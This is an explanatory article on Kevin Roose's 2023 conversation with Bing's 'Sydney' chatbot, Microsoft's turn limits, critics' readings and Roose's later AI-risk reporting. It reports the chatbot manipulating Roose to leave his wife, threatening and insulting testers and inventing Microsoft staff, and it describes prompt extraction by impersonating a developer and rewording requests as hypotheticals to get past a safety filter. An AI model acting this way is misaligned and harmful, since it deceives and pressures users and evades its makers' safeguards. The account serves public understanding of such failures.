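# Kevin Roose's 2023 conversation with Bing's "Sydney" chatbot and his turn toward AI risk

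## Roose's views on AI and the launch of Bing's chatbot

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who wrote a technology column for The New York Times until 2026 and, from 2022, hosted its podcast *Hard Fork* with Casey Newton. On the evening of 14 February 2023, he chatted for two hours with a chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, described destructive fantasies, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Two days later, the Times published the transcript with Roose's article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023, hereafter "the Sydney column"). Roose claims on his website that the conversation "sparked a global debate about AI safety", and other news outlets did pick up the story within days. He now writes for The Atlantic, has published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book on the race to build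 advanced AI, and hosts the show *Machine Gods* with Newton and NPR.

### How a chatbot comes to play a character

Bing Chat, the product Roose was testing, ran on a large language model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Such models are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) relayed OpenAI's example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". From billions of sentences, a model learns grammar, facts about the world and many of the writers' biases. Human reviewers then adjust it, following the company's guidelines, so that it answers questions acceptably. The finished chatbot still works by prediction, adding a likely next word or piece of a word to the text so far until the reply is complete.

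The model itself has no memory of what it wrote a minute ago. *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* (2023), by Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, describes how the software works around this by sending all the earlier questions and answers of the session along with each new question. The text that the model reads therefore grows with every turn, and much of it is the model's own output. After a gloomy reply, the model is continuing a conversation in which the chatbot is gloomy.

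The operator also puts instructions before the conversation, where the user does not see them. Bing Chat's instructions soon leaked. In *Bing* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a version that Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had extracted by posing as an OpenAI developer. The instructions give the chatbot's code name as Sydney and forbid it to disclose that name. They call for "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" answers and describe their rules as confidential and permanent. A chatbot can invent such a document on request, but Willison thought this one was genuine because several people had obtained effectively the same text by different methods.

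A persona is a consistent character that a language model plays in a conversation. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. The training text includes many characters, such as patient librarians, jilted lovers and the captive machines of science fiction. The reviewers' adjustments and the hidden instructions make the model likely to play the librarian. But its predictions depend on the whole conversation, so when the conversation starts to read like a scene from a novel, the most likely reply is one that fits the scene. Thompson noticed while using Bing that the most recent answer seemed to have the most influence. If he triggered a web search, the character he had coaxed out tended to give way to Bing's usual one.

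Thompson guessed that the model took on this particular character because it had found a "home" in a type common on the internet, the unappreciated over-achiever who constantly feels disrespected. Willison suspected that the training text contained too much bad science fiction. ChatGPT had produced nothing so odd in more than two months of public use, and he theorized that this was because OpenAI had trained it on people's choices among its answers, while Microsoft might have relied mainly on written instructions. These were guesses from outside Microsoft. Next-word prediction explains how a chatbot can adopt a persona, but not why Bing Chat adopted one so easily.

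### What Roose had written before February 2023

Roose knew most of this already. In a WNYC radio interview on 19 January 2023, *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*, he called ChatGPT a super-powered version of a phone's autocomplete and said it was bad at arithmetic because it only predicts the next word. He had also been writing about automation for some years.

Roose's 2021 book *Futureproof: 9 Rules for Humans in the Age of Automation* is a guide to working alongside machines, and it advises readers to cultivate the human skills that machines cannot replace. The advice draws on economic history, which Roose summarised in December 2022 in the Crooked Media podcast interview *Reading the GPT Leaves*. He said that some workers in the Industrial Revolution waited about fifty years before higher productivity raised their wages. When American car factories automated in the mid-twentieth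 century, wages rose almost at once, largely because the workers had unions. Roose concluded that the problem of distributing the gains is political rather than technological. In this account, the danger comes from employers and bad bargains, not from a machine with aims of its own.

*We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022), published on 24 August, reviewed the year's advances: the image generator DALL-E 2, the text generator GPT-3, and AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its subheading mentioned risk, and the column reported a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she had estimated a 15 percent chance that "transformational" AI would arrive by 2036, meaning AI good enough to bring about large economic and social changes, such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge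 jobs. She had since raised the figure to 35 percent, and she told Roose that the prospect "could be really scary".

Roose was reporting forecasts of transformative AI six months before his conversation with Sydney, but he did not adopt them. He gave sceptics and enthusiasts a paragraph each and told readers he was not asking them to take a side. In his own voice, he described more immediate harms: targeted misinformation, synthetic propaganda, and online conversations in which nobody could be sure who was human. He wanted politicians to learn how the systems worked, but without "stoking fears of an A.I. apocalypse". He also admitted to having relied on science-fiction shorthand and promised to write about AI without "hyperbole or Hollywood tropes". The Sydney column fits poorly with that promise, as it includes an aside about the point in a film where an engineer runs to pull the plug.

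Some readers thought even this went too far. The media scholar Dave Karpf replied the same day that technology journalists seemed convinced that "The Future is about to arrive". He granted that the breakthroughs in language models were real, unlike those promised for the metaverse, but he objected to the tone.

In the August column, Roose also gave his view of the Blake Lemoine affair. Lemoine was a Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. He published a conversation with it, contacted members of the government and hired a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put him on leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. Parts of the conversation closely resemble what Bing Chat's testers would later see. When asked to describe a feeling that has no name, LaMDA produced a line about "falling forward into an unknown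 future that holds great danger".

In the Sydney column, Roose recalled that he had "rolled" his eyes at Lemoine's credulity. His 2022 writing was gentler. There he noted that Google disputed Lemoine's claim of sentience and that many researchers had quibbled with it, but added that a weaker claim, that these models were becoming "eerily good" at humanlike conversation, would have been far less controversial. The two statements are compatible, but the harsher one is a recollection, from an article in which the narrator's scepticism makes the night's events more striking. After meeting Sydney, Roose still held the substance of this view, writing in the same column that the chatbot is not sentient.

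ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Roose reviewed it on 5 December in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (Roose, 2022), calling it the best chatbot yet released to the general public. He left open whether it was the beginning of the end for white-collar work or just "a nifty tool", and he described how users got around its restrictions by recasting a forbidden request as a thought experiment or a scene from a play. The column ends with the words "We are not ready." Roose did not quite say what we are not ready for, but the column mentions lost jobs, wrong answers, cheating at school and misuse. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, comes up only in one user's joke request that ChatGPT explain it in the voice of a man who keeps bragging about his pumpkins.

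Eleven days later, in the Crooked Media interview, the host Brian Beutler asked Roose directly about the larger dangers. Roose answered by describing other people's opinions. He said one camp, which included "serious philosophers and AI researchers", feared a rogue AI that could end civilisation. Another thought this totally overblown, and many people in the middle wanted safeguards. He said a hundred researchers would give a hundred answers. He was more willing to give his own view on usefulness. Beutler asked why anyone needed artificial general intelligence, or AGI (in Roose's usage, a general-purpose system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do), when narrow tools might be enough. Roose replied that general language models simply worked better, as anyone who had argued with an airline's customer-service bot could tell. He called it a matter of subjective judgment whether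 the added risk was worth it.

In the January interview with WNYC, he was, if anything, more relaxed. The fears they discussed were about cheating and jobs. He had recently written a column urging schools to teach with ChatGPT instead of banning it. He said he had been using the chatbot as a confidant and sparring partner, having it play a friend so he could rehearse a hard conversation. "It is interesting how easily humans start trusting these systems," he said.

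Judging by these pieces, Roose's views changed less than the Sydney column suggests. Before February 2023, he already thought that AI was advancing fast and that the public was not paying enough attention. He knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction and treated its proponents with respect, but did not join them. He had also warned about persuasive bots, though mainly as tools for propagandists. He had not expressed fear that a chatbot itself might try to influence an ordinary customer during ordinary use.

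### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Oreskovic (2023) reports in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search* that nearly 100 journalists and analysts attended. Google had dominated search for two decades, and Microsoft saw a chance to catch up. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the reporters that "the race starts today," according to Casey Newton, who attended and wrote *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* for Platformer.

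In its announcement, Microsoft described the underlying model only as a next-generation one from OpenAI, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft connected the model to Bing through its own layer, Prometheus. The company promised safeguards against misinformation and harmful content. It began with a limited preview and a waiting list, and planned to extend access to millions of people within weeks.

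Microsoft's main worry had been accuracy. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that the company had had OpenAI's technology for more than a year but had found it too inaccurate to use in search (O'Brien, *Is Bing too belligerent?*). Microsoft had also tested a prototype in India under the name Sydney. The launch demonstration still contained errors. Willison relayed Dmitri Brereton's finding that Bing had made up many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's finances.

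Roose was among the journalists with early access, and he was delighted. In *Bing just made internet searches interesting again*, he compared his "sense of awe" to his first use of Google as a preteen. He acknowledged mistakes in the answers, but thought that critics who fixated on them were missing what was amazing about the rest. He ended the column by making Bing the default search engine on his desktop computer and wrote that Google would have to "fight to get me back", a line that Newser repeated on 9 February. He withdrew the endorsement a week later.

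### What other testers encountered

By then, people from the waiting list were posting screenshots. In the best known, a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing Chat replied that it had not come out yet because the year was 2022. The user objected, and over the following turns the chatbot suggested that the user's phone had a virus, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and demanded an apology. "You have not been a good user," one message read. When another user pointed out that it could not recall earlier sessions, it responded with a long lament about lost memories and asked at the end why it had to be Bing Search. When von Hagen, who had published the hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, it called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important than not harming him. Willison collected all three cases on 15 February. He thought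 the screenshots were authentic because they resembled one another and because Thompson, whom he trusted, had reported the same patterns.

Thompson's own session also ran for about two hours. When he tried other people's prompts, he could not reproduce their results. He then asked Bing Chat to pretend that it was Sydney, free of its rules, and to say how it would take revenge on von Hagen. It produced several paragraphs, which vanished before he could copy them. In a new session he expressed sympathy for its predicament and asked what an AI that was its opposite would do. The chatbot described one named Venom and later several more opposites, including one called Fury. It also told him that it sometimes liked to be known as Riley, and as Riley it claimed much more freedom than Sydney had. Near the end he referred to Sydney as a girl and refused to apologise, and Bing Chat told him that he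 was not a good person. In Stratechery he called it the most "surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". He did not think Sydney was sentient, but for the first time he felt some empathy for Lemoine. The piece became his most-viewed article of the year, according to Stratechery's annual review (2023).

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, questioned the chatbot about its errors. It denied them, complained about news coverage and threatened to expose him. It also called him short, with an ugly face and bad teeth, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed there was evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. According to NPR's account, carried by WFAE (2023), the worst of it came when he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down. O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but he said in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot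 has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) that knowing this "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled".

These cases differ in how much the user contributed. Thompson asked for a character without rules, and the chatbot produced several. The *Avatar* customer wanted a cinema listing, and O'Brien asked a reporter's questions and found the chatbot turning defensive after only a handful. Hostility, at least, did not require a long session or a request to play a character. These cases don't show how often it occurred, since people tend to share strange conversations rather than dull ones.

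Bing Chat's "unhinged" messages were already in the news when Roose began his conversation with it on the evening of 14 February. Pringle (2023) had described them in Fortune shortly after noon that day. Roose's second question was about the chatbot's internal code name, and when it declined to answer, he supplied the name himself.

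## The transcript, Microsoft's response and how others read it

The Times published the full conversation, removing only some links and leaving the typing errors in. Roose sent 61 messages, and the chatbot replied to each. Roose's column about Sydney describes the most alarming replies accurately enough, but it leaves out much of what he typed to get them.

### From the rules to the shadow self

After Roose supplied the name Sydney in turn 3 (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), the conversation stayed mild for some time. Bing Chat declined to show its rules, said it felt good about them and, in turn 7, said there were none it wished to change. It said it would like to see images, starting with the Northern Lights. Roose then asked whether it had a lot of anxiety and, in a question that assumed some stress, what stressed it out. It denied both at first, but its second reply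 continued, "if I had to name something", and described users who try to trick it and make it "sad and angry".

In turn 15, Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds what they repress, and asked what Bing Chat's was like. Bing Chat looked the idea up on the web and replied that it was "just a chat mode". Then it suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wished it could change its rules, a wish it had denied in turn 7, when Roose first asked about it. In turn 16, Roose repeated the suggestion and asked Bing Chat to be "as unfiltered as possible". The reply included "I want to be free", "I want to be alive" and "I want to break my rules".

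The chatbot prefaced that outburst by saying that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". Roose's column makes clear that these would be the chatbot's thoughts if it had a shadow self, but omits the disclaimer. The transcript's headline, "I Want to Be Alive", leaves out both the hypothetical and the disclaimer.

Roose praised the chatbot for being honest and vulnerable, and in turn 21 he asked what destructive act might appeal to its shadow self. Bing Chat wrote a list that included hacking and propaganda, but the safety filter, a separate check that deletes or replaces messages that break the rules, removed it. Roose asked twice to see the list again. In turn 24 he recast the request as a hypothetical that broke no rules, and a list that included hacking and misinformation stayed on the screen. He asked for something darker in turn 25, and the filter deleted the answer, which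 by his account mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. In turn 39 he asked how the chatbot would hack into any system on the internet, and the filter deleted a third message, which had begun to describe talking bank and nuclear plant employees into handing over information. Roose's brief summaries are the only record of the three deleted messages, which contained the most extreme material of the night.

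By then the chatbot had asked to change the subject twice, in turns 23 and 26. Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him "pushy or manipulative". In turn 28 he told it that vulnerability was often the key to forming relationships, and the chatbot told him to leave it alone. He apologised, it said it forgave him, and in turn 30 he asked whether they could be friends. Roose summarised this exchange in his column by saying only that Bing pushed back "when it grew uncomfortable".

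### The declaration of love

Roose moved to what he called a lighter topic, the chatbot's favourite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. When he pressed for the names of the people who had built it, the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and said Alice had once made a cake with salt instead of sugar. These people are almost certainly invented, since Alice, Bob and Carol are the stock names in computer-science examples. When Roose said he could not find them on the companies' websites, the chatbot answered that they used false names with it. He called this unfair and asked how it felt, and the chatbot complained that they were using it, lying to it and hurting it. He suggested that they feared it would become too powerful and betray them. The chatbot repeated his sentence almost word for word and added that other AI systems had already done this. Because it had almost certainly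 made up the people it was complaining about, its complaints are not evidence of real mistreatment.

At the end of turn 41, the chatbot asked whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He replied, "i trust you and i like you!" It called him one of its favourite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret. He suggested "something you've never told anyone". After some build-up, he typed "yes! please tell me", and in turn 44 the chatbot said that it was Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", and that it was in love with him.

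Codex was OpenAI's model for writing computer code. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the product's safety measures, later disclosed that Bing Chat used GPT-4. The name Sydney was hardly a secret, since Roose had typed it himself about an hour earlier.

Roose wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere". It may well have felt that way, because he had told the chatbot he liked it but had written nothing romantic. But he had spent much of the previous seventeen turns talking about friendship, vulnerability and trust, and had just asked for a secret. A confession of love is a very common way for such a scene to continue.

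The next part is harder to attribute to Roose's prompting. He said he did not believe the chatbot, asked whether it was "love-bombing" him, asked to change the topic, and brought up movies and programming languages, but it kept returning to love. When he said he was married, it told him that he did not love his spouse. Every reply from turn 46 to turn 58 ends by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. This looks like a language model stuck in a loop, since each reply of that form makes another one more likely. A person trying to win someone over would probably have varied the approach.

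In turn 59, Roose asked the chatbot to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. It searched the web and gave sensible advice about materials, handles and types of debris, without mentioning love. Thompson had noticed that a web search had the same effect in his own session. Roose wrote in his column that Sydney "still wouldn't drop its previous quest", and its last message is another plea for love. But Roose had given it some encouragement. When the chatbot asked whether he wanted to talk about something else, he answered, "no, but i get the feeling you do."

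### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

The next day, Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott called the chat "part of the learning process" and said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He did not know why Bing had declared its love. He said that, in general, the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. He thought the conversation's length might have contributed, and said Microsoft might experiment with limits on length.

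On the same day, 15 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, gave a fuller explanation. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

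The transcript is a poor test of the first cause because Roose's fifteenth message is also the one about the shadow self, so either length or subject could have made the difference. O'Brien's exchange turned hostile after only a handful of questions, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The second cause fits the middle of the conversation well but the end badly, because Roose's tone had cooled by then and the chatbot's had not.

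Two days later, in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's conversation was in that 1 percent. After each session, the software would clear the context (the conversation so far), along with any persona that had built up.

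Microsoft then loosened the limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* covered the first increase, to 6 turns, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dated the next two to 8 and 14 March. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported 20 turns at the end of March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the June increase. Each limit would have cut off Roose's conversation at a different point:

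| Limit in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Last reply in Roose's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Refuses to show its rules, ten messages before the Jung question |
| Late February | 6 | 60 | Says it feels good about its rules |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Imagines seeing the Northern Lights |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | Wonders whether it has a shadow self |
| End of March | 20 | 200 | Invites more questions, one turn before the first deletion |
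| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Agrees to be friends, 14 turns before the declaration of love |

Under the first limit, Roose's 61 messages would have taken thirteen sessions over two days, with the context cleared each time. The figures in the table hold only if he would have asked the same questions in the same order. The limit made a slow build-up impossible but did not fix the model, so a user who knew about the limit could have opened with Jung and asked for unfiltered answers in the second message.

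### Roose on the chatbots that followed

In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), Roose wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had removed anything resembling a strong personality from their chatbots. He found the results dull, writing that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini talked "like obsequious dorks" and that Microsoft's renamed chatbot, Copilot, should have been called Larry From Accounting. He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, for the public as well as for its business. But he regretted the backlash his experience had fuelled, and he rejected the idea that chatbots had to be either "lawless AI homewreckers" or "censorious AI drones".

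Roose gives his column much of the credit for this change. His direct evidence is thin. He had heard that engineers at one company listed not breaking up his marriage as a top priority for a release. He also attributes the change to AI companies selling mainly to corporate customers, who are more cautious than the public. Microsoft's quick response is better evidence of the column's influence, but the company had also received complaints from other testers, and it published its post about long sessions a day before the column.

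Roose's memory of the conversation had also shifted a little. In his 2024 account, Sydney was "engaging in Jungian psychoanalysis", but in the transcript Roose is the one who brings up Jung.

### Provocation, improvisation and the mirror

The harshest criticism came from *It's a Chat Bot, Kevin* (2023), published in Pirate Wires, a newsletter on technology and politics. It called the Times piece "dishonest in its framing and execution", but accepted that the transcript was authentic and complete, unlike most of the screenshots then going around. The writer Dan Sinker made a gentler version of the complaint in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. He wrote that in a long chat with a bot that remembers only a limited stretch of text, "you are talking to yourself", and that asking it what it would do if it were not a bot is a strange request that will get a strange answer.

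Roose conceded part of this in his column, where he admitted pushing the chatbot "out of its comfort zone". Judging by the transcript, he should have conceded more. The charge of provocation is strong for turns 15 to 41, where he set the theme, ignored requests to stop and kept rewording questions after the filter was triggered, but much weaker for the later turns, where he tried to change the subject. Microsoft also planned to offer the product to millions of people, some of whom were going to push it as well.

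The most detailed analysis came from Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) annotated the transcript as improvised comedy, in which actors accept and build on whatever premise a partner offers. Microsoft's hidden instructions called for a positive, helpful character, while Roose suggested a dark hidden self. The model had to combine the two, and Roose's premise gained influence as his messages accumulated. McGregor attributed the chatbot's refusals to the safety filter. If the software added those refusals to the conversation, the model would have treated them as its own words and continued in the role of someone reluctant to talk.

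The transcript partly supports this last idea. The chatbot asked to change the subject two turns after the first deletion and immediately after the second, as McGregor would expect, but after the third it cheerfully described safety overrides and carried on. His broader claim is that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every reply. This is probably true but not very informative, since it would be equally true of a conversation in which Bing had stayed polite. He explains the declaration of love only by saying that such conversations are common on the internet and that this one had primed the model to get stuck.

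Others tried to explain why the chatbot took on the darker role so easily. A post called "The Waluigi Effect", listed in Gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory*, argues that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because describing the rules also describes how to break them. When Roose asked for a shadow self, he came close to asking for that opposite character directly. He discussed the theory on the podcast Probably Science (2023) that March. Later research confirms that a persona can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a study described in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and far less often without that instruction. But those researchers chose the persona in advance,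 so the result does not explain how one develops over dozens of turns.

Many critics worried more about the press than about the model. Roblog's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023) quotes an essay in which James Vincent of The Verge compared chatbots to a mirror. Vincent wrote that people suspect these systems are the intelligent machines of their stories partly because the systems learned from those stories. A philosophy professor wrote in Fortune (2023) that Sydney's replies reflected the toxicity of its training data and were no sign of an emerging mind. Experts quoted in Popular Science's *No, the AI chatbots (still) aren't sentient* warned that talk of hidden personalities distracted from real issues.

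This is an unfair description of what Roose believed. He wrote that Sydney is not sentient and that such models are "simply guessing" at suitable answers. The criticism is stronger when applied to his language. He described Sydney as a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped in a search engine, who turned into an "obsessive stalker". He explained how a language model works near the end, after the frightening parts.

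### A model its makers could not explain

Readers who worried about AI risk mostly agreed that Sydney was not a person, but they didn't find this reassuring. Michael Dorf, a law professor, pointed out that viruses are not sentient either. In *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2023), he argued that a model trained on human writing also learns to imitate malevolent impulses, and that an external filter offers little protection if a hacker can switch it off. He found Scott's reply to Roose "wholly unsatisfying". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, later made a similar argument about AI systems in general. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he said that whether such behaviour comes from role-play or self-awareness doesn't matter for his policy views, because nobody can fully explain or predict it either way.

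On LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic collected other testers' screenshots under the title *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. Fine-tuning is the additional training that turns a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that this kind of behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. In the comments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a less frightening explanation, that Bing ran on "a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry", without the training on human preferences that ChatGPT had received. Willison had guessed something similar. Hubinger's hypothesis implied that the problem would get worse as models improved, while Gwern's explanation implied that Microsoft could still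 add the training it had skipped.

Later evidence favours Gwern. Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4, and Gwern considers the missing training confirmed too. The same thread quotes a Wall Street Journal report by Dotan and Seetharaman (2023) that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about the dangers of rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. It also quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, who called the episode "a genuine surprise". He wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His claim about feedback seems wrong, since Gwern's directory includes a 2022 post titled "This AI Chatbot 'Sidney' Is Misbehaving".

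Microsoft says in its April 2023 document that experts began trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and that it put Bing itself through numerous rounds of such tests before the preview. Yet it lists the problem with long conversations among the things it learned during the preview. Either the testers did not hold conversations like Roose's or the company did not act on what they found.

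In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave probably the most balanced assessment. He thought the chatbot was acting out a familiar kind of story and had no goals of its own, that Gwern was probably right about the training, and that Bing posed no risk of global catastrophe. He was disturbed that everyone, including people in the field, had to guess, and that companies were racing to build powerful systems without knowing what they had built. He expected Microsoft to make Bing less strange and feared that this would falsely reassure people.

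People who shared his worry disagreed about what the public would learn. One contributor to the forum discussion *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* called the episode a great lesson, because the chatbot was too weak to do harm but people could easily imagine it doing so. Another expected people to conclude that Microsoft had shut the chatbot down and there was nothing left to worry about. Gwern later argued in the LessWrong thread that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people who already see a danger count the event as a warning, while everyone else sees a bug that was fixed.

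### What one conversation can establish

A single transcript is enough to prove that Microsoft's chatbot, with its hidden instructions and safety filter running, could tell a user that he did not love his wife and keep insisting after he objected. Microsoft did not dispute the record. An NPR report carried by the Boston station GBH noted that many other testers, including NPR, had also had strange experiences.

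The transcript cannot show how often this happened, or why. Chatbots normally choose among likely next words with some randomness, so the same questions can produce a different conversation, as Stratechery's Thompson had found with other people's prompts. Finding out whether length or subject mattered more would have required many conversations, including long ones on mundane subjects and short ones about Jung. Roose mentions that he could have cleared the log and started over that night, but he wanted to see whether Sydney would return to search mode. Three days later, the 5-turn limit made long conversations impossible for anyone outside Microsoft.

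## Roose's reporting on AI risk after the conversation

### What Roose said had changed

In the Sydney column, Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with AI models. He now worried that the technology would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and that it might eventually carry out dangerous acts of its own. The first fear came from the conversation itself, in which the chatbot had spent an hour trying to talk him out of his marriage. The conversation gave less support for the second. In the same column he reassured readers that Bing could only talk about hacking and viruses, not act on those ideas, and he did not mention extinction.

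Five days later, Roose told the story again to Derek Thompson in an interview for The Ringer. He still thought Bing Chat was the most advanced conversational AI he had used. He also thought Microsoft's surprise was noteworthy, because it meant the company had not expected people to use the product this way. By then the chatbot refused to discuss its feelings, rules or limitations.

Roose made his strongest statement in an interview for the Next Big Idea Club on 2 March 2023, when he called the episode "one of the biggest changes of opinion I've had in my career". He was talking about Bing, which had thrilled him when it compared electric bikes that would fit in his car and alarmed him a week or so later. The broader claim that the night "fundamentally changed" his views on the power and peril of AI comes from the interview's introduction and is not a quotation from him.

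Roose had spent the intervening two weeks asking AI experts what had happened. Some of the answers satisfied him, including that he had asked a chatbot about its shadow self, so "what did you expect?" This concedes more to his critics than the column did. He was still bothered that Microsoft could not say why it had happened.

In the same interview, he said that AI did not need to be sentient to be scary, and that it could disrupt society even if it never improved. He asked the host to imagine such a chatbot egging on someone who was lonely, depressed or prone to violence. He thought "the die is cast" on whether the world should agree not to build AGI. He doubted that AGI would arrive in a single moment and expected the list of things people do better than machines to keep shrinking. In these interviews he worried about manipulation, systems nobody could explain and work, but human survival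 did not come up.

Roose's later accounts mostly describe the column's effect on the industry. In February 2024, he called it "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write", citing congressional hearings and a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin. His tone was far less foreboding than it had been the year before. He wrote that the year since the column had been surprisingly tame, and that chatbots were not seducing users en masse, creating bioweapons or mounting large cyberattacks. He supported the people working on safety and alignment, but also thought that AI might need to be unleashed "a little" to solve big problems. The stories he chose to report reveal more about what he had come to believe than these accounts do.

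### The labs and their dissenters

On 30 May 2023, Roose reported in the Times on a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message.

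The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It committed nobody to any action, and the companies went on building larger models. But it changed who was making the argument. In December 2022, Roose had described fear of a rogue AI as the view of one camp among several. Six months later, the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement of it. We can't tell from their signatures how large the risk is, but they made it much harder for a technology reporter to treat the subject as a fringe concern.

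That July, Roose published a profile of Anthropic after several weeks of visits to its offices, as the company prepared to release its chatbot Claude 2. He found the staff preoccupied with catastrophe. One employee put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 20 percent. Anthropic defended its business by arguing that researchers can't study the dangers of powerful models without having such models. Roose raised the objection that one more well-funded competitor speeds up the AI race. His sources had joined Anthropic largely because they already believed in the danger, so their anxiety is weak evidence for it. Critics later complained that he relied too much on such insiders.

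In his next major story on AI risk, published on 4 June 2024, Roose reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessly racing to build AGI first. One of the organisers was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April. According to The Week's *The god in the machine*, he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving, and he saw "something like a 70% chance" that AI would catastrophically harm humanity or wipe it out.

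Nobody has to accept that number to judge the group's demands, which were about who is allowed to speak. In an open letter, thirteen people, most of them from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over safety risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
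- promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already made a concession on the first demand. In May, after an outcry over its exit agreements, it told former employees it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or take back their vested shares.

Sixteen months after the Sydney conversation, Kokotajlo also told Roose that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India, apparently with an early GPT-4, without approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. The board existed to review such releases, and the Indian tests were a chance to catch the chatbot's behaviour before the American launch. Roose had been looking for an explanation of that behaviour, and he now learned that an ordinary corporate failure had helped to allow it.

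### AI companions and the death of Sewell Setzer III

In his February 2024 column, Roose named Replika and Character.AI as exceptions to the general dullness of chatbots. He wrote that they had "built successful businesses out of personality-driven chatbots" and counted them among the more interesting things happening outside the biggest companies.

He then spent a month using such apps and created 18 companions, including a therapist, a fitness coach and a mentor. On his website, Roose sums up the result as "surprisingly good company". He liked consulting the characters and rehearsing hard conversations with them, as he had already done with ChatGPT, but disliked the apps that mainly sold sexual content. He discussed the project in Every's *Kevin Roose Has 18 New Best Friends* (2024), an interview with segments on the unpleasant side of AI dating and the risks of young people relying on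 AI for friendship. The month was a limited test of the products because Roose was a married adult on assignment who could stop whenever he liked.

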